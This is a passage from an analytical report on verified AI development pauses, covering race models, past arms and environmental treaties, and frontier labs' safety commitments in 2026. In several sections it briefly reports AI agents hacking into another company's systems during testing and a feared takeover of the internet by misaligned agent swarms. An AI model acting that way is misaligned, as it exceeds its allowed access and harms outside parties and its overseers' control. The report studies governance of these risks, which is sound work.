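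The outcome then depends on the response. A member that raises a concern gets an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. These deadlines are short enough even for a window of a few months. This matters because, in Gan's example, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can demand more monitoring or call for sanctions, but again only by consensus.

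A member may take what the draft calls protective actions without the council's approval. If it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, and other measures have failed or time is short, it may sabotage, seize or bomb the computers involved. The other members promise not to retaliate. The threat is probably credible against a small country, but it may not be against a nuclear power that has outgrown the rest, because carrying it out could be worse than letting the breakout proceed. Gan's leader sometimes prefers to wait for the same reason. The commentary mentions stronger devices, such as switches that would let each side shut down the other's chips, but the draft does not include them.

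Plan A puts more weight on ensuring that a country would gain little from a breakout. It places each side's newest computers where the other could reach them if the agreement collapsed. The institute considered dismantling all AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild. It decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because it thinks inspections can be enough.

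Other countries also limit how long a two-state pause can last. The institute expects the next-closest country to catch up with the United States and China within a couple of years if the pause isn't enforced elsewhere. Even without that limit, the pause in Gan's example can last only about as long, so a longer one would need both a cap on chips and many more members.

### Would either state choose to pause?

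A verified pause requires both governments to want one. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose once between racing and pausing, where racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. In the model, the choice depends on the gap between the states, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain they are that anyone can build superintelligence, and how bad they think losing control of it would be.

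In a simplified model, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −K. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, whether one state races or both. If two equal states both pause, each wins half the time and expects 0.5. If one races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it expects 0.85 − 0.15K. Each state therefore prefers to keep pausing while the other does if K is above about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe is more than twice as bad as victory is good. But if its rival races, a state does better by racing too, because the risk is the same either way. Above the threshold, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other.

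Roussel and colleagues find three other patterns. If a catastrophe seems bad enough, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. If it seems much less bad, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, a confident leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. The researchers argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing expert statements and opinion polls, but polls of the public are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe.

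Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal programme and an accelerated one that neglects safety, and only one of them gets AI that can do most human work. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived danger, both accelerate, even when both would be better off slowing down together.

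These games explain why a government might sign an agreement, but they model a single choice, so they can't show whether it would stay in. Roussel and colleagues also set aside the problem of verification, which is the source of Gan's clock.

The two approaches also differ on the effect of fearing catastrophe. In the one-shot game, greater fear always makes a pause easier. In Gan's game, it also makes a government less willing to restart when it catches the other cheating. Fear alone can sustain a pause only if it is so strong that neither state would break out even unopposed. Otherwise, governments still need a response to cheating that they would actually carry out.

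By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk but had announced nothing as specific as either draft. After a summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China referred in its account to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that promise.

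An incident channel could save some of the weeks between discovering a suspicious programme and deciding how to respond. Neither government could use it to learn how many chips the other has. Both have reason to start counting soon, because the count gets harder with every month that chip stocks grow before a pause.

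## What do past treaties show about holding a member that grows?

A pause between two great powers would eventually need more members, and each new member would be tempted to keep developing AI while the others held back. No treaty yet limits frontier AI development, so the evidence on how states respond to that temptation comes mostly from treaties on pollution and weapons.

### Why treaties with many members tend to demand little

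Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) argued that a treaty without an outside enforcer keeps many members only if it adds little to what they would have done anyway. His 1998 version makes the argument using only arithmetic, with an example in which five identical countries each choose whether to cooperate, for instance by cutting pollution. A country that cooperates gives up 4, and each of the five, itself included, gains 3. A country that cooperates alone loses 1 overall, but if all five cooperate, each gains 11 overall. The countries first decide whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories then do whatever is best for them as a group.

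| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 22 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 33 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 44 |
| 5 | 11 | – | 55 |

Two signatories stay in the treaty, because if one left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get 0. But a third country gets 6 outside the treaty and only 5 inside, so it stays out, and the five countries get 22 in total out of a possible 55.

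If cooperating costs 13 instead of 4, all five countries sign. If one left, the other four would each lose 1 by cooperating, so they would stop. Every member knows that leaving would end the treaty, so all five stay. But full cooperation is now worth only 2 to each country, or 10 in total. In this model, the stable treaty is the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating, and that group is large only when the gain from cooperating is small.

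In an example from a paper published by FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, ten countries each choose how much pollution to cut. They get a total of 38,000 if they act alone and would get 200,000 if they all cooperated. The stable treaty has three members and raises the total to 57,200, which achieves about 12% of the increase possible with full cooperation. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out.

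These models assume that outsiders enjoy the full benefits, that countries cannot pay each other, and that all countries are identical, so none can outgrow the rest. Suppose one of the five countries in the 13-cost example builds more industry, which raises its cost of restraint to 16. It would lose 1 by staying, so it leaves and the treaty collapses. The other four were gaining 2 each, so they would be better off if together they paid it slightly more than 1 to stay. If its cost rose above 23, the payment needed would exceed their combined gain of 8.

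### Repeated play, thresholds and trade

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, which should make free riding easier to punish. But they would want to renegotiate rather than carry out a threat to stop cooperating forever, so Barrett uses the milder punishment that Farrell and Maskin proposed, in which the offender cooperates for a while and the others do not.

With two countries and a cost of 4, the payoffs match those in Farrell and Maskin's example, and the victim carries out the punishment. With five countries, each of the four victims gets 3 by punishing and 11 by forgiving, so they forgive. In this example, then, repeating the game doesn't raise the limit above two members. The FAO paper finds the same pattern when rich countries pay for conservation abroad. Full cooperation can include at most three payers when it would gain a group of 20 about 1,823, and up to 71 when it would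 gain a group that size 0.02.

A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. If all five countries had to ratify before anyone cooperated, each would seem to be choosing between a payoff of 11 and nothing. But if four had ratified and the fifth refused, the four could still get 8 each by going ahead without it, so the fifth has little reason to believe they would stick to the clause. The clause is credible in the 13-cost example, where four countries would lose by going ahead without the fifth. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their clause requires, and suggests that such clauses mainly help countries coordinate.

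Trade measures make staying outside a treaty less attractive. Suppose again that cooperating costs 4, and that signatories refuse to trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.4 for each signatory and costs the signatories nothing. Before trade losses, joining leaves a country 1 worse off. With two signatories, an outsider loses 0.8 in trade and stays out. With three, it loses 1.2 and joins, and the rest follow. A participation threshold of three would help keep the treaty from stalling below that number. In practice, signatories lose trade too, and Barrett warns that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

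In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) argue that pessimism about such agreements has gone too far. In one of their examples, the stable treaty has only two members if the cost of cutting pollution rises steeply, but nearly everyone joins if the cost rises almost in proportion to the cuts. They also show that large treaties can last without sanctions, payments or long commitments if countries have the right expectations about what would happen after a collapse.

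Suppose, for example, that any of Barrett's five countries can reopen the treaty in any period, and that each new negotiation produces either a treaty among all five or a weak one between two, which its members drop at the next opportunity. With a discount factor of 0.9, the full treaty can last if each negotiation has between about an 11% and an 85% chance of producing it. Below 11%, four members would rather tolerate a free rider and receive 8 each than dissolve the treaty and start again, so a country that stayed out could collect 12 indefinitely. Above 85%, a country could stay out for one period, collect 12 and expect to be back in a full treaty almost immediately.

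Karp and Sakamoto expect similar results for unequal countries, as long as they are not too unequal. A member that grows much faster than the rest could break that condition.

### Japan and the naval ratios

In February 1922 five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed Britain and the United States about 500,000 tons of large warships each, Japan 300,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) credit this treaty and its London successor with suppressing competition in these ships until the mid-1930s.

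Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was ending the treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, it explained that it wanted to end the ratio system and found it "inadmissible" for the treaty to continue. Japan had asked the other powers to join it in giving notice, but they had refused. In *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), the American government accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

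The ratios had no procedure for adjusting to a member's growth, but the timing of Japan's exit doesn't fit very well with the idea that it left because it had outgrown its share. Japan stayed in during the 1920s, even though Congress was so unwilling to pay for warships that, without any treaty, Japan's fleet would probably have been more than three-fifths the size of America's. Its rivals also didn't think it had become strong enough to gain by leaving. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were convinced that they would win a naval race, and the *Los Angeles Times* welcomed one.

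Domestic politics explains more of Japan's departure, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to political change. By 1934 the army had conquered Manchuria and naval officers had assassinated a prime minister. Japan's new leaders valued cooperation with Britain and America less and freedom to expand more. Growth may have made them more confident, but a treaty can lose a member whose aims have changed even if its strength has not. A formula that raised Japan's share as its industry grew might have kept a government that wanted more ships, but probably not one that objected to having a ratio at all.

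### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to admit inspectors, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. A member can leave on three months' notice by citing "extraordinary events", as in the draft AI treaties.

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, hoping for Soviet power reactors. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. In a 1994 deal, the United States promised two modern reactors and regular shipments of fuel oil, and North Korea froze its plutonium programme. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea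 left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The United Nations Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

North Korea kept its reactor, plutonium and trained scientists when it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the capability it had built up as a member made leaving more attractive. Much of its expertise came from Soviet training before it joined in 1985, so the treaty's offer of civilian assistance was not the main cause of that capability. North Korea had also probably begun cheating years before it left, and its security had worsened because the Soviet Union, its main protector, had collapsed in 1991. These explanations for its exit overlap, and a regime that feared attack would have wanted a weapon even if its abilities had grown more slowly.

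Germany and Japan are further evidence that growing capability does not by itself make a member leave. Both became far more capable of building nuclear weapons than North Korea ever was, and both stayed in the treaty. They had American protection and large export industries to lose. A treaty can therefore hold a member whose capabilities grow if the member's reasons to stay grow as well. In these cases, most of those reasons came from alliances and trade outside the treaty.

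### Missiles outside the INF Treaty

An outsider's growth can also make a treaty less valuable to its members. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed almost 2,700 of these missiles, under inspections that were unusually intrusive for the time.

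China was not a party, and over the next three decades it built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The treaty barred the United States from matching them on land. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it would leave, and the treaty ended that August.

The American government gave Russia's violation as its legal reason for leaving the INF Treaty, but President Trump had also cited China when he announced the plan. The United States might have stayed if Russia had complied, because it could still answer China with missiles on ships and aircraft. It might also have tolerated Russia's violation for longer if China had had no missiles of the kind the treaty banned. China's growing missile force probably made the United States less willing to stay, and Russia's violation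 made leaving easier to defend. The treaty had no provision for raising its limits as an outsider built more missiles, and China had little reason to join a ban that would have eliminated much of its missile force.

Five years passed between the public accusation and the withdrawal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that such delays are typical because Washington, to protect arms control as a process, is reluctant to respond seriously to violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Articles in War on the Rocks are more hopeful, arguing that rivals can agree on limits even in tense periods and that people often misunderstand the effects of violations. However, a five-year delay would strongly encourage a party weighing whether to cheat.

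New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor in place. American officials had wanted China to take part in future limits, and China's growth made a new agreement harder to reach. But the war in Ukraine did more to damage New START. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* places the breakdown in the context of that war. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after invading.

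### The Montreal Protocol planned for growth

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Unlike the arms treaties, it included terms specifically for members that were going to grow.

In 1987, developing countries used very little of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricts, but forecasters expected India and China alone to account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. The Protocol gave countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year a ten-year grace period, during which they could increase their use. It also banned trade in the chemicals between members and non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the market open to outsiders shrank as more countries joined.

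These terms attracted few of the developing world's major CFC users. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) reports that only Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela had joined before the negotiations in London. China and India could make the chemicals themselves, so the trade ban did not threaten their supply. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover the cost of switching to substitutes. China joined the protocol immediately, and India and Brazil followed in 1992. Rich and poor countries had equal representation on the fund's executive committee, and decisions needed a majority of each group. By early 1999 rich countries had paid in more than $847 million.

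Growth still gave members bargaining power. The Protocol was due to freeze developing countries' CFC use at its 1995–97 level, so a country that used more in those years got a higher limit. The country could also expect the fund to pay for converting any extra factories. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant making halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. The fund's committee refused and ruled out paying to convert or close plants built after August 1995. By 1999 China was making 90% of the world's halons. Malaysia said it would have to delay phasing out CFCs unless it received more money.

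In 2000, DeSombre could not yet tell whether the large producers would keep their promises or what they would demand in return. Developing countries largely stopped making CFCs by their 2010 deadline. Emissions later rose, and scientists traced the increase mainly to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the scientists published their measurements.

The Protocol could also change quickly. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on chemicals the Protocol already covered, and the change bound every member six months after notification, including those that had voted against it. Rich countries had originally promised to halve their CFC use by 1999, but later agreed to phase CFCs out completely by 1996.

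Other explanations for this success have little to do with how the treaty handled growth. Barrett notes that the benefits of banning the chemicals so far exceeded the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban them even if no other country did. The remaining difficulty was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to non-members.

New substitutes for CFCs also helped, and companies developed them partly because of the treaty. DuPont, the largest American producer of CFCs, had stopped looking for substitutes around 1980 and resumed only in 1986, when international limits looked likely. By 1988 companies were announcing substitutes at competitive prices for some uses. For other uses, substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, but many customers switched because the United States taxed CFCs heavily. The Protocol therefore shows that payments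 and delayed obligations can hold growing members when the underlying bargain is favourable. It is weaker evidence that they would work where every member gives up a lot by restraining itself.

### When inspection itself is a threat

Arms treaties are rare, so few have had to hold a growing member. They are rare even though two rivals could keep the same balance of power more cheaply if both armed less. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspections could dispel that fear, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse them because the rival would also learn how to attack them.

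In one model of arms control, one state might arm and the other might respond with an attack or an arms build-up of its own. A deal can hold only if the inspecting state is likely enough to detect cheating but doesn't learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total and the inspected state could get 40 by shutting the inspectors out and arming. The deal can then offer the inspecting state at most 60. Without inspections, the inspecting state could get 50 from a conflict. If light inspections are enough to deter cheating and raise that to 55, a deal remains possible. If only thorough inspections would deter cheating, and they raise it to 65, no division of the 100 satisfies both states.

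Without this side effect, a deal would always be possible in the model, even if one state could arm very quickly. Its rival would lose nothing by signing, because it would see the breakout at once and respond exactly as it would have without a deal. This assumes that the rival stays equally able to respond. An AI company that had moved its researchers to other work during a pause might be less able to respond than if it had never signed.

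Growth makes both requirements harder to meet. As a state becomes more proficient, a secret programme could succeed sooner, so others have to watch that state more closely. Closer inspection exposes more of its secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. Nearly all the obstruction took place at Saddam Hussein's palaces or at sites belonging to the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

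Between the world wars, governments limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. But factories for civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal how small its stocks of war material had become. If France had seen this, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

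During the Cold War, talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks, SALT I, succeeded in 1972, after satellites had let each side count the other's silos. The INF Treaty covered mobile missiles, which were harder to track, so it needed on-site inspectors. Early in the negotiations, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final treaty limited inspectors' access and used a sensor at a missile factory that could detect banned missiles leaving the site but did not reveal how the permitted ones worked.

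The three settings differ greatly, and their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the argument is hard to dismiss as a special case. Governments may still use security as an excuse for refusing limits they dislike for other reasons. Politics also affects when deals happen. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that verification hardly matters until both sides are willing in principle to make a deal.

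### How far the comparison with AI holds

An AI agreement might need only a few members at first, because few states and companies can build the most advanced systems. That is encouraging, since small treaties are the most likely to achieve a lot. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites the four-member North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty as a success. But chips and methods spread, and an AI agreement that ignored the next tier of developers could face the problem that China posed for the INF Treaty. The Montreal Protocol's founders brought in future producers while those producers were still small. An AI agreement could do the same, though a grace period that let newcomers increase their most dangerous work would be much riskier than one for refrigerants.

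Parties to the old treaties also had more time to respond. Members of the naval treaty had to give two years' notice before leaving, and a battleship took years to build. Developing countries faced their first binding limits on CFCs in 1999, twelve years after the Protocol was signed. Even the Protocol's fast procedure took six months to bind members after notification. Two years into the pause that Gan modelled, the response window is shorter than six months. An AI agreement would probably need limits that tighten automatically, with votes reserved for changes nobody foresaw.

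Large data centres, like battleships, are expensive and hard to hide, but the work inside them is more like interwar aviation because the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. States want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones, a dilemma described in *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023). To tell the two apart, inspectors might have to see a company's methods, its customers' data or a government's military projects. A better approach, based on the INF sensor, may be to build devices that report only whether a computation breaks the rules. A rival would still have to trust that nobody had tampered with the device, and a growing developer would have the most to gain from tampering.

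Private companies were important in only one of these cases. DuPont came to support international limits because it faced stricter American rules anyway and could sell the substitutes that buyers worldwide would then need. AI companies have no comparable product to sell in place of more capable models, so restraint will lose them sales unless customers or regulators start to demand proof of safety.

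Companies and traders also look for gaps between national rules. CFC smuggling flourished because the Montreal Protocol let developing countries keep producing CFCs after rich ones had stopped, and American taxes made legal supplies expensive. In some American ports in the 1990s, only drug smuggling was worth more. DeSombre expected the trade to fade as old car air conditioners wore out, so the Protocol could withstand it for a few years. But an AI developer that rented forbidden computing power abroad could do lasting damage in those few years.

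## What happened to AI companies' safety promises as their rivals advanced?

AI companies have published safety promises since 2023. Nobody pays a company to keep such a promise, and the company can rewrite it at any time. It will probably keep the promise only while doing so hurts it less than the embarrassment of breaking it would. A change of wording may therefore show where a participation constraint has started to bind, meaning that the company no longer gains more from keeping the promise than from breaking it. But companies also revise their policies when they learn more about the risks.

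### How an unconditional pause became a conditional one

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Other developers' actions could excuse Anthropic from pausing only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 the company added a much wider exception. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would then add little to the total risk.

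In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a promise to delay development, but only if it was both leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its promise to pause was that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that tests for dangerous capabilities had proved too ambiguous to settle when a pause was due. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic also had far more to lose by keeping the promise than when it made it. In 2023 the dangerous capabilities were some way off and the company had little revenue to lose, whereas by 2026 a pause could have made it fall behind the frontier.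 Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that by November 2026 the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Some critics wanted it to stop regardless of what its rivals did, which went further than the promise it had dropped.

Other companies had already made their promises depend on rivals. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and warned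 that it might adopt them only if others did too.

OpenAI's third condition becomes easier to meet as the existing risk grows. Suppose a rival's system carries a 5% chance of a serious accident each year. If a second company lets its own chance rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, it raises the total by less than a tenth, and a third company can then reason the same way. A clause like this could in theory deter a rival from releasing the dangerous system. But the rival loses little when others lower their safeguards, apart from its share of the added danger, and each company judges for itself whether its conditions have been met.

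### Promises that wait for someone else

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's central statement, which is that Anthropic would expect to slow down or stop for a while if its closest rivals did so too and it could verify that they had. The institute wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. It acknowledged that a credible pause needs agreed rules for starting, ending and settling disputes, but it proposed none.

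This kind of promise requires nothing of a company until its rivals act, so every developer could sincerely make it and none would ever stop. The promise could still matter if the danger is in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm would slow down if it expected the other to. But a company that can't see into its rivals' data centres has little reason to expect that, so the useful next step was to build ways to check whether rivals were slowing down.

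In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not promise to slow down themselves. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved. Axios quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI had helped with the wording.

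### Stopping after an accident

By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic had each unilaterally paused some training. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic had two incidents of its own and then paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the July statement.

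These pauses are weak evidence that a company would give up its competitive position for safety. A developer whose agents attack outsiders has a defective product, and repairing it protects sales. The pauses were also short and came close together, so probably neither company lost much ground to the other. Each decided for itself when it had done enough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

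### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) made a more general proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger.

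His plan had three steps, not necessarily in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they could check its training as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

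Rival CEOs responded to Dario Amodei's plan within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Altman also said OpenAI would admit evaluators, who would have offices, badges and company laptops under Amodei's plan.

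That was a real gain, because evaluators inside a laboratory can notice a breach that outsiders would miss. But none of the replies specified a speed limit or what a company would lose by exceeding it, so a company in any position could easily agree in principle.

Amodei has said publicly when he would no longer want to hold back. Pacing among democracies, he wrote, "will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over China's. If American companies slowed down by more than that lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead. This limit is a participation constraint that American companies don't control. If Chinese developers close half the gap, the amount American companies can slow down also halves, even if every one of them has kept its word.

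Anthropic's position makes its proposal harder to interpret. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for everyone to slow down. A speed limit that applies equally to all developers preserves the leader's place, so a leader's support for one is weak evidence of what it would sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan is a much more demanding test because the leader has to wait until its rival catches up.

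### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors the abilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including the risk that they hack into systems in unintended ways.
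2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted no limit on how fast they could develop AI or how capable their models could become, and the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

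The accord has no penalties, and its structure leaves little room for the signatories to create any. Each company is to "partner with" its own auditor, according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The auditor's findings go to that company's board, and nothing in the published terms obliges the company to show them to the other signatories. If one company broke the accord, the others might never learn of it and so could not respond.

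A company that pulled far ahead could easily keep honouring the accord, because auditors cost little compared with a frontier training run and the accord doesn't require anyone to wait. It resembles the treaties Barrett studied, which nearly everyone joins because they require little. Audits could still catch dangerous faults and would give a stricter agreement something to build on. The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

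### A six-week delay and a fourteen-day wait

Anthropic's most expensive voluntary steps came two months later, shortly after it sold shares to the public. On 30 November it disclosed that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei said he might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

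Amodei described the leading American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, waiting six weeks used up about half of it. The wait is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices than anything in the September replies, because no rival had promised to wait too.

The sacrifice may also have been smaller than it looked. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If investors reward restraint, a company gives up less by slowing down than it does in the race models. But one morning's trading can't establish that investors reward restraint, and they might react differently if a rival's model took Anthropic's customers.

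The second step was a 14-day waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait that long before using it for research to make later models more capable, but it can use the model for safety and security work immediately. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) pairs this commitment with a proposed law that would make all frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen the wait.

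The mathematician Olle Häggström found the voluntary version hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude remain before humans lose control. Waiting 14 days for each one would then gain 84 days, if no progress took place during the waits.

In practice they would gain less, because the company can continue its research with the previous model. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. Researchers using the old model for 14 days do work that would take 9.3 days with the new one, so the company loses 4.7 days. Over six generations, that adds up to 28 days. If each wait were 60 to 90 days, the total would be four to six months. That is no more than the lead American companies usually have over China's, which Amodei estimates at six to twelve months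 at most.

| How much faster research is with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 3 times | 9.3 days | 40 days | 60 days |

The wait slows a company's research more as AI takes over more of that research. A company that has just trained an unusually capable model gains the most by skipping the wait, yet the rule is meant for such models. Anthropic described its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, so it could stop them without breaking a promise.

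Häggström would rather Anthropic stopped altogether, whatever its rivals do, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. The Anthropic Institute argued in June that a lone pause would only change which company was in front. They disagree about whether stopping would change anyone else's behaviour. Supporters of stopping alone believe that the announcement would alarm governments and the public. Amodei believes in a milder form of influence, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. This could spread the use of evaluators and audits, but it is less likely to spread a pause, since a rival that copied the pause would give up the chance to overtake.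 Mowshowitz also objects, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices.

The table below compares the year's main promises and proposals. The last column is a judgment based on the incentives, not on the companies' statements.

| Promise or proposal | What triggers it | Who checks | What a company loses by breaking it | Would a company that pulled ahead still want it? |
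|---|---|---|---|---|
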